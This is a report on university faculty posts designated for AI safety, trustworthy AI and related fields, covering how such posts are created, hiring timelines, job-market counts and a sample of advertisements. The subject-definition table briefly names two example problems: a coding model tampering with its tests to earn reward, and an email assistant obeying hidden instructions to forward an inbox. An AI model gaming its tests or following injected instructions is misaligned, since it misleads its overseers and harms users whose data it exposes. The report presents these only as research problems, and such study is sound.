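# Faculty Positions Designated for AI Safety and Trustworthy AI

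## What is a designated faculty position, and how is one created and filled?

Since about 2022, some universities have advertised faculty posts in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, or in a related subject such as alignment, trustworthy AI or responsible AI. A post is a designated position if its title, its advertisement or the terms of its funding name one of these subjects. Like other professors, whoever gets the post runs a research group, finds grants, supervises doctoral students, and teaches courses that may have little to do with safety. The designation reflects what the university wanted when it began hiring, but professors do change subject later, and few universities would stop them.

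### The subjects

Departments use these labels loosely, and the meanings overlap.

| Term | What it covers | A problem someone might work on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | Preventing harm from AI systems; advertisements use the term in several senses | How can a tester find out whether a chatbot would help a novice make a dangerous virus? |
| Alignment | Making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend | A coding model earns a reward whenever its program passes the tests. How do its developers keep it from learning to tamper with the tests? |
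| Trustworthy AI | Robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and security in AI systems | Does a program that spots skin cancer stay accurate when the photographs come from a different camera? |
| Responsible AI | The ethical and social side of building and using AI | When a hospital's triage software misjudges a patient, who should answer for it? |
| AI security | Protecting AI systems from attack, and the use of AI in attack or defence | An email assistant opens a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. How can its designers make it ignore them? |
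| Safety assurance | Showing, with structured evidence, that a system is acceptably safe | What evidence would justify putting a driverless shuttle on public roads if a neural network detects the pedestrians? |

Fairness could go under trustworthy AI or responsible AI, and much of AI security is also trustworthy AI. "AI safety" is the label most likely to mislead. The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026) was a permanent post in a research group that has spent nearly four decades on safety assurance for complex computer systems, with industrial partners such as Rolls-Royce. York wanted specialist knowledge of both AI and software safety analysis, the methods engineers use to work out how a program could contribute to an accident. Someone with a doctorate on the alignment of language models might not have qualified without training in those methods, even though the title also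 describes their field.

### Where the post comes from

Before a department can hire, it needs a faculty line, which is a continuing post in the budget. When a professor retires or leaves, the line remains, and the university must decide how to use it. The University of Oklahoma's *Request for Regular Faculty Searches* (2023) requires a dean who wants to fill a line to tell the provost, the university's chief academic officer, whether the new hire will replace someone in the same area or meet a need elsewhere. A line that belonged to a compiler specialist can therefore become a line in AI safety, though the compiler group will probably object.

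Departments justify their requests for faculty positions in writing. Texas Tech University's *Application for Funding a Faculty Line* requires them to base the justification on the strategic mission and hiring priorities of the department, the college and the university. At the University of Louisville, a request goes from the dean to the budget office and then to the provost, and any of the three can stop it. Some universities decide the whole year's hiring at once. Under Miami University's *Hiring Procedures for Tenured and Tenure-Track Faculty*, each dean writes a staffing plan in the spring, and the approved plan becomes the basis for hiring in the next academic year.

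Safety posts can also be created through cluster hires and endowed chairs. In a cluster hire, a university fills several posts on one theme together, often across departments. It might, for example, hire a computer scientist, a lawyer and a philosopher to work on responsible AI. An endowed chair is a professorship that draws on the yearly payout of an invested gift. The donor and the university agree on the chair's subject when they sign the gift agreement.

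A gift can also pay for the start of an ordinary post. The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2025) began with three years as a research fellow, funded by the Joan & Irwin Jacobs Foundation, with a lectureship to follow in 2028. York calls this a proleptic lectureship. The university's *Proleptic lectureships probation procedure* describes a version that fits this post, in which outside money covers the research years and the department then takes over the salary. The gift lets the post start sooner, but the department commits to paying most of the cost.

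### A North American search, month by month

An American department hoping to fill an assistant professorship for autumn 2027 might follow the calendar in Northeastern University's *Full-time Faculty Recruitment* (2025), which is fairly typical. Deans request new and replacement posts by late August, and the provost's office authorises searches in September. The dean and department head then appoint a search committee, and the dean tells it the rank, field and responsibilities of the post. The advertisement goes out in October.

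The choice of field, whether AI safety or another, comes before the search committee's first meeting, though its members still have some say over the wording of the job description. In Oregon State University's *Academic Faculty Search Timeline variations*, the committee reviews the job description, suggests edits and sets the screening criteria. The department's wider faculty may have helped decide beforehand what the department needs.

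Applications arrive between October and January. *The Academic Job Search* (Yadav, 2026) lists the usual contents as a research statement of about three pages, a teaching statement, three to five letters of reference, and sometimes a statement on diversity. Many applicants now come from a postdoctoral fellowship, a fixed-term research job after the doctorate. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had completed one, up from 15% in 2018, while the share who moved directly from the PhD fell from 38% to 30%.

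The committee narrows the applicants in stages. At Oregon State, it first removes people who lack the minimum qualifications, then sorts the rest by strength, then picks a group for video interviews. *2022-2023 US CS Faculty Job Hunting Experiences* (Liu, 2025) places the video interviews between December and March and the campus visits between January and April. A visit lasts a day or two. The candidate gives an hour-long job talk to the department, meets professors one at a time, and sees the dean and the department chair. The assessment continues over dinner. Most of the people the candidate meets work in other areas (Yadav met a theorist who began by saying he had never written a line of code), and a safety researcher has to persuade them too.

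Universities differ over who makes the final choice. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Senate Faculty Hiring Process Overview for Search Committees*, the faculty vote on the proposed candidate and the department makes an informal offer. After the administration approves the appointment, the executive vice chancellor or the chancellor sends the official offer. Oregon State advises against a vote of the full faculty on the finalists. It prefers to collect detailed comments from the faculty and leave the decision to a hiring official, who can also send the committee back to the applicant pool, reopen the search or close it without hiring anyone. Most offers go out between February and May, once the university has agreed to the salary and the start-up money for a laboratory, equipment and students.

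Many searches fail. Liu knew of a candidate whose interviews stopped halfway because the department's budget had changed. An October advertisement for a professor of AI safety is good evidence that a university had the budget and wanted to hire one at the time, but weaker evidence that someone started the job the following autumn.

### What committees say they judge

Amato and colleagues advise committees to give more weight to the quality and impact of research than to the number of publications. They were writing for the Computing Research Association, which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies. They treat the standing of a conference or journal as useful but not decisive evidence of a paper's quality. They also want researchers to get credit for software and data that others use, with experts judging the intellectual contribution, because a popular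 program may contain no new idea. If committees follow this advice, it should help safety researchers who build tests for AI models.

Candidates describe hiring as depending on more than the quality of their research. Liu ranks research direction first among the factors that decide an application, followed by the potential to win grants and then publications. This is one person's impression of one hiring season, but it fits what Yadav saw as a student member of Stanford's hiring committee, where excellent applicants lost out because the department was hiring in a single area or because several areas were competing for one slot. Yadav also watched a senior professor skim some applications by reading only one letter in each, from a referee at another university who had never supervised the candidate and so had no prior reason to be kind.

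In 2026, AI began to make the value of a publication record less certain. Goldberg (2026), writing from Oxford's computer science department, explains in *Mathematics and AI* that mathematicians judge young colleagues by the open problems they have solved, and that AI models can now solve many such problems in minutes, sometimes without adding any understanding. Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, argues in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that rewarding whoever solves a problem first now pushes everyone to use AI as fast as possible and explain as little as they can get away with. Harlev wants hiring committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they expect to stay valuable.

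The University of Oxford's *Oxford Computer Science Faculty Hiring*, the vacancy page for two posts that start in September 2027, includes a note to candidates about the growing use of AI in mathematical research, including theoretical computer science. Appointment panels will assess overall scientific merit and will not rely on journal metrics or paper counts. They want candidates whose work has advanced understanding in their field, and a candidate can earn credit for adding new understanding to a result that another person or a company reached first.

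Oxford gives no rule for judging a paper whose central proof came from an AI model. A panel could treat the paper as the candidate's own achievement, discount it, or ask what the candidate understood and added. The last option seems closest to the spirit of Oxford's note. Oxford also gives no separate advice for candidates whose research is experimental, as much safety research is, beyond its general promise not to count papers.

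### Tenure track and permanent lectureship

The assistant professor who starts in the autumn of 2027 will be on the tenure track. A tenure-track position is a probationary professorship, found mainly in North America. The university decides whether to make the job permanent, usually after about six years and with letters from outside experts. Tenure makes a professor very difficult to dismiss. Professors who are denied it have to leave, and Illinois State University has a "terminal" appointment for tenure-track faculty who have learned that they are in their last year.

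A British lecturer holds roughly the same rank as an assistant professor, although in the United States the word usually means someone who only teaches. The contract is permanent from the start, subject to a much shorter probation. The University of York's *Academic staff probation procedure* sets a normal period of two years, with formal reviews at 12 and 21 months against a plan agreed between the lecturer and the head of department. The dean approves the result, and York can extend the probation or end the employment. Durham University's *Guidance Notes* set a one-year probation, and the university expects to confirm the vast majority of its new staff. Oxford is an exception, since the posts in the University of Oxford's *Two Associate Professorships or Professorships of Computer Science (with Tutorial Fellowships)* (2026) become permanent after a successful review within the first five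 years, which is close to an American timetable.

Permanent does not mean tenured, however. Court (1997), in *Memories of jobs for life*, dates the effective end of jobs for life in British universities to November 1987, under legislation that became the Education Reform Act of 1988. A British lecturer in AI safety gets job security earlier than an American assistant professor, but has less of it than the American would have after getting tenure.

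### Four strengths of designation

In an open-area search, a department accepts candidates from any field of computer science. Oxford's two current posts are open-area, as were the seven it advertised the year before. In a targeted search, the department accepts only candidates from certain research areas, or prefers them. Liu writes that when an advertisement names a research direction, applicants from other areas "generally have no chance". A targeted search for AI safety therefore spares safety researchers most of the competition they would face in an open-area search.

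Targeted searches vary a good deal in how firmly they commit the department. A designation can take four forms, from strongest to weakest:

1. Safety is in the job title, as in York's Lecturer in AI Safety.
2. Safety is the only area the department wants, under a general title such as Assistant Professor of Computer Science.
3. Safety is one of several preferred areas. The University of Maryland's *Open Rank Faculty, Department of Computer Science* has this shape, with cybersecurity and computer systems as the areas singled out.
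4. Safety appears in a general list of subjects, the way algorithms, databases and operating systems do further along in the same Maryland advertisement.

The number of designated positions can vary widely depending on how much of this list is included in the count. Suppose a department has three openings and mentions trustworthy AI among ten areas of interest. A broad count would include all three positions, even if the department then hired two database researchers and a roboticist. Counting only positions with the subject in the job title avoids this overcount but misses every department that wanted a safety researcher and advertised under a general title. Both methods miss safety researchers hired through open-area searches, because those advertisements don't mention the subject.

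Even job titles can be unreliable. The University of York also advertised its 2026 post as *Lecturer in AI* (2026), with the same reference number, salary, dates and required knowledge of safety analysis. That version leaves "safety" out of the title and names a different research group. The shared reference number suggests a single vacancy. A search of job titles for "AI safety" would find only one version, and someone reading both for their content could easily count the post twice.

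## How many computer science faculty positions are there, and how many name safety?

Nobody publishes a regular count of the faculty positions that name safety. Craig Wills, a professor at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, counts advertised computer science faculty positions each autumn. The 2026 edition lists 588 positions, 29% of them in AI and closely related fields. It has no category for safety, so the evidence on how many positions name safety is indirect, and it suggests that the number is small.

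### How Wills counts positions

Each edition is named for the year the jobs start. For the 2023 edition, *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, Wills (2022) gathered advertisements that appeared between August and mid-November 2022 on the job boards of the Computing Research Association (CRA), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the Chronicle of Higher Education and HigherEdJobs, and on a mailing list for people who teach computer science. Wills kept only tenured and tenure-track positions in computer science departments or closely related programmes, at institutions that award at least a bachelor's degree. He left out lecturers, instructors and researchers, and posts in other departments, such as electrical engineering or business, that wanted someone with a computer science background.

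These rules exclude some designated positions. York's permanent lectureship in AI safety would be excluded because of its title. The rules would also exclude a professorship in AI ethics in a philosophy department and any post that a university first advertised in January.

The 2023 edition has 965 positions at 437 institutions, but the number of positions is partly an estimate. 348 institutions gave a specific number of openings, while the other 89 used phrases such as "multiple positions". Wills counted these as four positions each at the 100 American graduate programmes that U.S. News ranks highest and three each everywhere else, because earlier surveys had shown that these numbers were typical. These estimates account for 321 positions, a third of the total. Comparisons between years are more reliable, since Wills applies the same rule to every year.

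For example, in Johns Hopkins University's 2025–26 advertisement, *Tenure-Track Faculty*, the department expects to make "multiple offers across multiple hiring tracks at all ranks". The advertisement would count as four positions whether the department hires two people or ten.

Wills measures demand for a topic both by counting the advertisements that mention it and by dividing the advertised positions among the topics listed. An advertisement for one position that lists human-computer interaction, security, machine learning and robotics adds one mention to each topic, but only a quarter of a position. A department that wants three security researchers adds three positions to security. The second measure is better for judging how much departments are willing to spend on a subject, because a department can list more interests without spending more.

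### A larger share of fewer positions

Wills groups the topics into 16 clusters, one of which combines AI, data mining and machine learning. In CRA's summary of the 2020 edition, this cluster led with 20% of positions and security followed with 16%. Security overtook it in the 2023 edition. After the pandemic began, Wills found only 235 institutions advertising for the 2021 edition, 40% fewer than the year before, but the number was back to 400 a year later.

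| Edition | Institutions advertising | Positions | AI, data mining and machine learning | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 394 | | 20% | 16% |
| 2022 | 400 | about 885 | between 16% and 20% | 19% or less |
| 2023 | 437 | 965 | 16% | 19% |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% | 21% |

The 2022 entries for positions and shares are inferred from Wills's comparison of that year with 2023. The abstract of the 2023 edition gives AI's share of positions as 18%, and people who quote the edition tend to use that figure. The abstract is probably wrong, because the body of the report lists 18% as AI's share of mentions and 16% as its share of positions, and also describes a drop to 16% from a peak of 20%.

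The 2026 figures come from *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on the recruitment website Academic Jobs. The AI share is the highest since the series began. The total number of positions fell by 33% from 2024 to 2026, and is 39% lower than in the 2023 edition. *Computer Science Jobs in Academia*, on the same website, describes the fall only as being "from previous highs".

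AI's share of positions reached a record mainly because the total fell. Over three years, the number of AI positions rose by about a tenth, from about 154 (16% of 965) to about 171 (29% of 588), while the number of other positions fell by almost half, from about 811 to 417. If the earlier share was 18%, as in the abstract, the number of AI positions did not rise at all. Departments seem to have protected their AI hiring while they cut the rest.

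Academic Jobs also writes that nearly half of the positions target "AI-related fields". That is true only if every security position counts as AI, including positions in cryptography and digital forensics that may have nothing to do with AI.

The 2026 drop in positions may last longer than the one in the pandemic. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, a yearly survey of departments that award doctorates in computing, found that new computer science enrolments fell by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees, 10.3% for master's degrees and 15% for doctorates. Universities often justify hiring professors by the number of students they have to teach, so lower enrolment weakens the case for new positions. The 2027 edition of Wills's count will probably show whether the drop has continued. It should appear around the end of 2026, since earlier editions came out in December or January.

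AI can still help a department get a position approved when money is short. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Harvard's dean of science proposed themed searches as a way to secure new posts during a hiring freeze. At least five AI-related searches followed, involving at least eight departments. They seek people who will apply AI in their own fields, such as statistics and the life sciences. Wills's count doesn't include these searches because it covers only computer science departments, and the positions need not involve safety.

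### From advertisements to hires

About a quarter of these searches end without a hire. Wills surveyed 148 institutions for *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2022*. Together they sought 379 professors and hired 289, or 76%. The failures were concentrated in smaller programmes. Among institutions whose highest computing degree is a bachelor's, 37% hired nobody, compared with a few per cent of those that award doctorates.

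The Taulbee Survey gives a similar result for 2025. CRA invited 226 departments, schools and colleges in the United States and Canada to take part, and 141 replied. According to *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, the survey's chapter on professors, 101 of those that replied tried to hire 388 assistant professors and hired 303, or 78%. They filled a smaller share of associate professorships, 26 of 46, or 57%.

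The most common reason departments gave for an unfilled position was that the candidate turned down the offer, which accounted for 45 of the 98 responses. In another 21, the department had found nobody who met its hiring goals, and in 15 the search was still going on. These responses cover every role, including teaching staff and postdoctoral researchers, so the proportions for assistant professors may differ. Still, if a department advertises for a safety researcher and hires nobody, it is quite possible that someone received an offer and chose another job. A failed search doesn't necessarily mean that the department lost interest or that the field has no good candidates.

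The number of professors also fell in 2025. CRA tracks 89 departments that have reported faculty numbers every year since 2020, so changes in which departments responded don't affect the trend. The number of assistant professors in these departments fell by 6.6% in a year, to 1,100, but was still 20.2% higher than in 2020. The number of associate professors fell by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%. All three ranks shrank together for the first time in this period, so promotions cannot explain the drop in assistant professors.

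Departments reported that 39% of their faculty losses were retirements, 38% were moves to another academic job, and only 7.5% were departures to industry. Because professors move between universities, hiring overstates growth. Of the 218 new assistant professors whose previous job is known, 74 came from another school, and many of them probably left a vacancy there.

Departments nevertheless expect to grow. Those that answered CRA's question about plans had 1,475 assistant professors and expected to have 1,645 a year later, an increase of 11.5%. CRA collected these answers between October 2025 and February 2026, in the same hiring season in which a third fewer positions were advertised than in 2024. The decline may have been smaller at departments that award doctorates, which are the only ones Taulbee covers, whereas Wills also counts colleges that teach undergraduates. But the plans still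 look optimistic, because to add 170 assistant professors, these departments would also have to replace everyone who leaves or gets promoted.

Departments do not always hire in the area they advertised. In Wills's survey of 2022 hiring, AI made up 26% of the positions that departments filled. Data science, AI and databases together were 32% of the positions the same departments had sought, and data science alone was about 16%, so AI was at most about 16%. Data science made up only 6% of the hires. Presumably many departments advertised for a data scientist and hired a machine learning researcher instead. A department could similarly hire a safety researcher after advertising for another area.

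Security accounted for 19% of the positions sought and 15% of those filled, but only 6% of new doctorates. Safety researchers who work on attacks against AI systems might therefore do well to apply for security positions, which departments have more trouble filling. Whether security professors would accept this work as part of their field depends on the department.

### Why the clusters hide safety

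None of the 16 clusters is for safety. The nearest topics in the 2023 edition are spread over at least six of them.

| Cluster | Listed topics closest to safety | Work that might go there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, data mining and machine learning | AI ethics and fairness | Checking whether a lending model turns down some groups unfairly |
| Security | Privacy, trusted computing | Preventing a chatbot from revealing medical records in its training data |
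| Robotics and cyber-physical systems | Autonomous and vehicular systems | Testing whether a driverless car notices a child in the dark |
| Software engineering | Software quality | Collecting evidence that an insulin pump's software is safe |
| Theory and algorithms | Formal methods | Proving that a controller can never open two valves at once |
| Other computer science | Ethics, responsible computing | Studying who should answer for an automated benefits decision |

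The last column is only a guess at where each kind of work would end up. An advertisement for someone who works on the alignment of language models would most likely count under artificial intelligence or machine learning, and nobody could then tell it apart from one for someone who makes language models faster. Wills has good reason to keep the clusters as they are, because changing them would make the shares for different years no longer comparable. He puts topics that are rare and fit nowhere else into two "other" clusters.

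The 2023 edition allows a rough upper limit for some of these topics. Wills charts every topic that reached 1% of either mentions or positions, and AI ethics and fairness, responsible computing, and ethics all fall below 1% on both. There were 1,678 mentions in total, and 695 positions named at least one topic, so each of the three had fewer than 17 mentions and the equivalent of fewer than seven positions. AI safety, alignment and trustworthy AI do not appear in the full list of topics, so either no department used those words or Wills recorded them under a broader topic.

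That was in the autumn of 2022, and the window closed two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The limit shows how low the starting point was, but it is a poor guide to 2026 because interest in AI safety has grown greatly since then.

### Counting from job boards

An actual count could start with the subject tags on a job board. In a set of computing listings from January 2026, AcademicJobsOnline's *Job Listings* had one position tagged "Trustworthy AI" and five tagged "Machine Learning". A set from May had one position tagged "Security and Trustworthy AI", one tagged "Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, Ethics" and four tagged "Machine Learning". Both sets date from after most American deadlines, so they cannot represent the whole year.

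The tags are also inconsistent. In April 2025 AcademicJobsOnline had 14 positions under "Artificial Intelligence", three under "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning" and two under "Artificial intelligence and machine learning". Since even AI is listed under three names, a search for one exact phrase will miss some of the safety positions. The most common of these tags was "All areas", with 19 positions that can't be counted under any one subject.

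CRA's job board has the opposite problem, because its categories are broad. The University of Denver's *Tenure-Track Faculty* (2023) was listed under seven categories, including one for AI, robotics and vision and another for security, privacy and cryptography. None of the seven is for safety, so a department that wanted a safety researcher would have had to choose a broader category.

Searching the full text of advertisements finds more positions, including some with a general title that mention safety further down. It also returns many irrelevant results, because American universities often add a paragraph on campus safety to job advertisements, and many ask for "alignment" with the university's mission. A person has to read every result, or at least the sentence containing the search term.

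Duplicates are harder to notice. An advertisement from Wentworth Institute of Technology, in Boston, that includes "responsible/ethical AI" appears to be posted twice on the same board. One version uses a different character for some of its hyphens, so a program that looks for identical text would miss the duplicate. The Johns Hopkins search on the ACM's board was also on a board for biologists, under the title *Tenure-Track Faculty 2025-2026*. A careful counter would compare employers, departments, deadlines and salaries as well as titles.

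Job boards also mix professorships with other jobs and leave old listings up. AcademicJobsOnline had nine listings under its AI tag, including a search that the University of Oregon had withdrawn and others that were past their deadlines. In August 2026, the site's computing listings included a postdoctoral post and two jobs at Cornell's ornithology laboratory as well as tenure-track positions.

The largest error comes from advertisements that name many areas. Wentworth's lists 13 topics, including responsible AI. Under Wills's rule for dividing positions, responsible AI would count as a thirteenth of a position. Studies of the wider job market commonly use a more generous rule. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains that the data company Lightcast counts a posting as an AI job if it lists at least one AI skill. Applied to safety,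 that rule would count Wentworth's advertisement as a whole safety position.

An invented example shows how far apart the rules can be. Suppose a full-text search finds five advertisements:

- an assistant professorship in AI safety;
- the same assistant professorship on a second board;
- a postdoctoral fellowship in alignment;
- one professorship that names responsible AI among 13 topics;
- "multiple positions" at a highly ranked department that names trustworthy AI among ten areas.

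The count should exclude the duplicate and the fellowship. If one mention of safety is enough, the remaining three advertisements amount to six positions, because the highly ranked department counts as four. They amount to about one and a half under Wills's rule, and to one if only job titles count. None of these counts is exactly wrong, but someone could choose the highest to show that safety hiring is booming or the lowest to show that it barely exists. The weighted count seems the best single number, and anyone who publishes it should include the title count and the list of advertisements so that others can check the decisions.

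### What 5, 20 or 40 positions would amount to

Without a real count, we can only work out what different answers would mean. The numbers of safety-titled positions below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Safety-titled positions | Share of all 588 positions | Share of about 171 AI positions | Share of about 123 AI positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
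| 40 | 6.8% | 23.4% | 32.5% |

The figure of 171 is 29% of all 588 positions. Wills calculates the shares only from positions that name a topic, so 171 is right only if the remaining positions would divide in the same way. In the 2023 edition, 72% of positions named a topic. If the same was true for 2026, about 423 positions did, and 29% of those is about 123. Safety-titled positions all name a topic, so 123 is the better figure to compare them with.

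Both AI columns assume that every safety-titled position belongs in the AI cluster, but a post in safety assurance might belong in software engineering, and one in AI security might belong in security. The count of safety positions would also have to follow Wills's other rules, which exclude British lectureships, fellowships and posts in philosophy or law. Dividing a worldwide count of AI safety jobs by a total that is mostly American and limited to computer science would overstate the share.

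The numbers are so small that a single error matters. If there are five positions, counting one of them twice inflates the total by a fifth. A rise from five positions one year to eight the next could be the start of a trend or one department hiring three people.

Even hiring at the level in the middle row would change the profession slowly. If departments filled 78% of 20 safety positions, the rate that CRA reports for assistant professors, they would hire about 16 people. That is roughly half a per cent of the 3,300 or so tenured and tenure-track professors in the 89 departments that CRA follows. At that pace, it would take many years before a typical department had someone with safety in their title.

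For job seekers, positions that name no area may matter more than those that name safety. There were about 270 positions with no named area in the 2023 edition, including about 110 at the highest-ranked graduate programmes, while each of the ethics and responsibility topics had the equivalent of fewer than seven. A safety researcher who applied only to positions that named the subject would have missed most of the jobs open to them.

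## What research do the advertisements ask for?

Departments advertising in this area most often want people who work on security, explainability or fairness. Of 24 advertisements from 2022 to 2026 for continuing posts, 12 mention security and only one mentions alignment.

The 24 advertisements came from keyword searches in English. Fifteen are from the United States, eight from the United Kingdom and one from Ireland. The searches did not cover Canada, continental Europe, Asia or Australia, so the sample may be missing many posts there. Binghamton University, in New York State, placed six of the 24, so it has a large influence on the results. Some advertisements cover more than one opening, so the sample represents more than 24 jobs. It excludes York's 2025 post because that began as a fellowship.

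### What York, Binghamton and Arizona mean by safety and trust

The University of York treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. The group that advertised the 2026 lectureship works on safety cases, the written arguments central to safety assurance. The group's partners include Jaguar Land Rover and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

Suppose a warehouse robot uses a neural network to detect people. A safety analyst lists the ways the robot could injure someone, such as driving into a worker it failed to detect, and works back to the faults that could cause each accident. In ordinary software, the analyst can often trace a fault to a line of code or a badly written requirement. But a neural network learns from examples, so no particular line of its code handles detecting people in dark clothing. The analyst needs other evidence, such as tests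 in poor light, or a safeguard, such as a second sensor that stops the robot even if the network misses someone.

York accepts a doctorate in AI, safety analysis or a combination of the two. It also wants the lecturer to follow current research in some part of AI, such as large language models or explainability. York doesn't mention the problem of models that pursue the wrong goals.

Binghamton University used "AI safety" in quite a different sense when it advertised for an assistant or associate professor of AI and Society to start in September 2026. The first of five headings in *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor* is "AI Safety, Trustworthiness, and Adversarial Systems". It covers attacks on AI systems, bot detection (finding automated accounts that pose as people), coordinated fake behaviour, and platform integrity (keeping a social network free of manipulation). A shorter version,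 *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society*, cuts most of the detail but keeps bot detection and platform integrity.

Three of the other four headings are also mainly about life online: harassment and radicalisation, misinformation, and machine learning for analysing social media. This is close to what internet companies call "trust and safety", which means dealing with abuse on their platforms. A researcher who exposes networks of fake accounts would fit the post very well, but one who studies whether language models hide their reasoning would have to present the work as building "robust and trustworthy AI systems", which is also under the safety heading, or rely on the statement that the areas are "not limited to" those listed.

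The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence*, which had a deadline in December 2025, advertised several assistant professor posts in the College of Information Science. Applicants needed expertise either in AI-driven cybersecurity and cyber operations or in "trustworthiness, explainability, or fairness in AI", so the college could fill every post with cybersecurity specialists. A copy of the advertisement on another job board, the University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)*, includes teaching in information science or "cyber science" among the duties.

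Two years earlier, the University of Arizona had been less specific. Its *Assistant or Associate Professor in Artificial Intelligence* was open to people from all areas of AI, with trustworthy AI, or bias and equity in machine learning, as a preferred qualification. The same search looked much more targeted on a job board for philosophers, where *Assistant or Associate Professor* listed "Trustworthy AI; Bias & Equity in Machine Learning" as the area of specialisation, filed under applied ethics and the philosophy of computing. Someone counting positions from that board would have recorded two posts in trustworthy AI, although the full advertisement was for two posts in AI and listed the specialisation only as a preference.

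### When the title and the text differ

Jobs with "trustworthy AI" in the title are often security jobs. The advertisement for Old Dominion University's *Assistant/Associate Professor of Trustworthy AI*, in Virginia, opens by describing the area as AI and "Network and Communications Security". The University of East Anglia's *Associate Professor in Cyber Security and Trustworthy AI* is for someone who can combine AI security with 5G and 6G networks, cloud security and cyber-physical systems (physical equipment controlled by computers). The term "trustworthy AI" does not appear after the first sentence of that advertisement, and a specialist in explaining the decisions of neural networks would probably struggle to get an interview.

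Other advertisements are much broader than their titles. The full title of Stony Brook University's *Assistant/Associate Professor* advertisement includes "Trustworthy AI in the era of Large Language models", but the department wanted people from all areas of AI and machine learning, particularly trustworthy AI, AI for science, and generative AI for programming. Binghamton University's *EIP Professor for Trustworthy AI* (2025), for a tenured full professor, lists 11 areas of trustworthy AI. They include explainable AI and securing generative models, which the phrase normally covers, but also "AI in energy systems" and AI in manufacturing and supply chains, which need not involve trust.

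The University of Glasgow's advertisement for a *Lecturer/Senior Lecturer/Reader in Foundational AI*, which closed in May 2025, had a neutral title but sought people who try to prove that AI systems are "responsible, unbiased, trustworthy, secure and robust against adversarial behaviour". One way to do this is formal verification, in which a researcher writes a property as a precise mathematical statement and uses software to prove that the system always satisfies it. For example, a proof could show that an insulin controller never recommends more than the maximum dose for any blood-sugar reading within the permitted range, whereas testing it on a million readings shows only that it behaved well on those million. The researcher has to state the property exactly, which is easy for a maximum dose but very hard for "never help someone commit a crime".

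The University of Colorado Boulder also asked for formal methods in its advertisement for a position in Trustworthy and Scalable AI Systems, which was out by the end of 2024. Candidates needed interests that combined AI with computer systems or programming languages. Boulder reasoned that researchers in programming languages and formal methods have already studied the kind of automated reasoning needed to check whether a system is safe and fair.

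Advertisements that use the same umbrella term can attract completely different candidates. The University of Nottingham's *Transitional Assistant Professor* (2025) is a permanent post in responsible AI in a computer science school, but candidates did not need a doctorate in computing. Nottingham listed law, psychology, sociology and the digital humanities among the possible backgrounds, alongside fairness and explainable AI. Few people could have been strong candidates for both this post and Boulder's, even though Nottingham described its field as "Responsible and Trustworthy AI".

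Some departments gave little detail beyond the label. University College Cork's advertisement for a *Senior Lecturer of Trustworthy AI* (2024) listed no topics and described the role as steering and strengthening the school's research and teaching in the area. UT Austin's School of Information sought up to two people for its *Assistant Professor in Building Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI Systems* position (2024). The University of Oklahoma (2022) wanted an assistant professor in "Trustable AI", with explainable AI as a way to make systems understandable, reliable and robust.

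The remaining advertisements list a relevant subject among several others. The University of Bath's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists AI security as one of three preferred areas, with natural language processing and reinforcement learning. Bath's later *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer / Reader in Artificial Intelligence* widens this area to "AI Security/Assurance/Verification". King's College London's *Lecturer in AI & Cybersecurity* (2025) includes the security and privacy of AI in a list running from computer forensics to security testing. Trustworthy machine learning is one of several topics in the University of Surrey's *Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and trustworthy AI is one of nine in the University of Oregon's *Assistant Professor of Computer Science* (2025), a search Oregon later withdrew.

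UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026) has the broadest description of safety work among the recent advertisements, including "the interpretability and controllability of AI systems". Binghamton University's *Open Faculty Positions in the School of Computing* comes closest to the vocabulary of alignment researchers. It lists four senior openings, one of them in "AI Interpretability, Alignment, and Safe Scientific AI". Three of the four are at "Senior Faculty-Level or Equivalent", so they may not all be tenured professorships.

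### The 24 advertisements

The designation column uses the four strengths described earlier, from "title" (the strongest) to "list" (the weakest). If an advertisement's date is uncertain, the table shows the year the job starts.

| University | Year | Rank | Department | Designation | Topics named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Oklahoma | 2022 | Assistant professor | Combined search | Title | Explainable, reliable and robust AI |
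| University of Arizona | 2023 | Assistant or associate professor | Information | Preferred | Trustworthy AI; bias and equity |
| CU Boulder | by 2024 | Assistant professor or above | Computer science | Title | Formal methods, programming languages, systems |
| UT Austin | 2024 | Assistant professor | Information | Title | Human-centred, ethical and responsible AI |
| University College Cork | 2024 | Senior lecturer | Computer science | Title | Trustworthy AI only |
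| University of Nottingham | 2025 | Assistant professor | Computer science | Title | Fairness, explainability, law, social science |
| University of Glasgow | 2025 | Lecturer to reader | Computing science | Only area | Formal verification, bias, security, theory of neural networks |
| Binghamton University | 2025 | Full professor | Engineering college | Title | 11 areas, including safety, fairness, security and explainability |
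| University of Oregon | 2025 | Assistant professor | Computer science | List | Trustworthy AI |
| University of Arizona | 2025 | Assistant professor | Information science | Preferred | Cybersecurity; trustworthiness, explainability, fairness |
| King's College London | 2025 | Lecturer | Informatics | Preferred | Security and privacy of AI |
| University of Bath | 2025 | Lecturer or senior lecturer | Computer science | Preferred | AI security |
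| Binghamton University | 2026 start | Assistant or associate professor | Computing | Preferred | Adversarial AI, bots, platform integrity, fairness |
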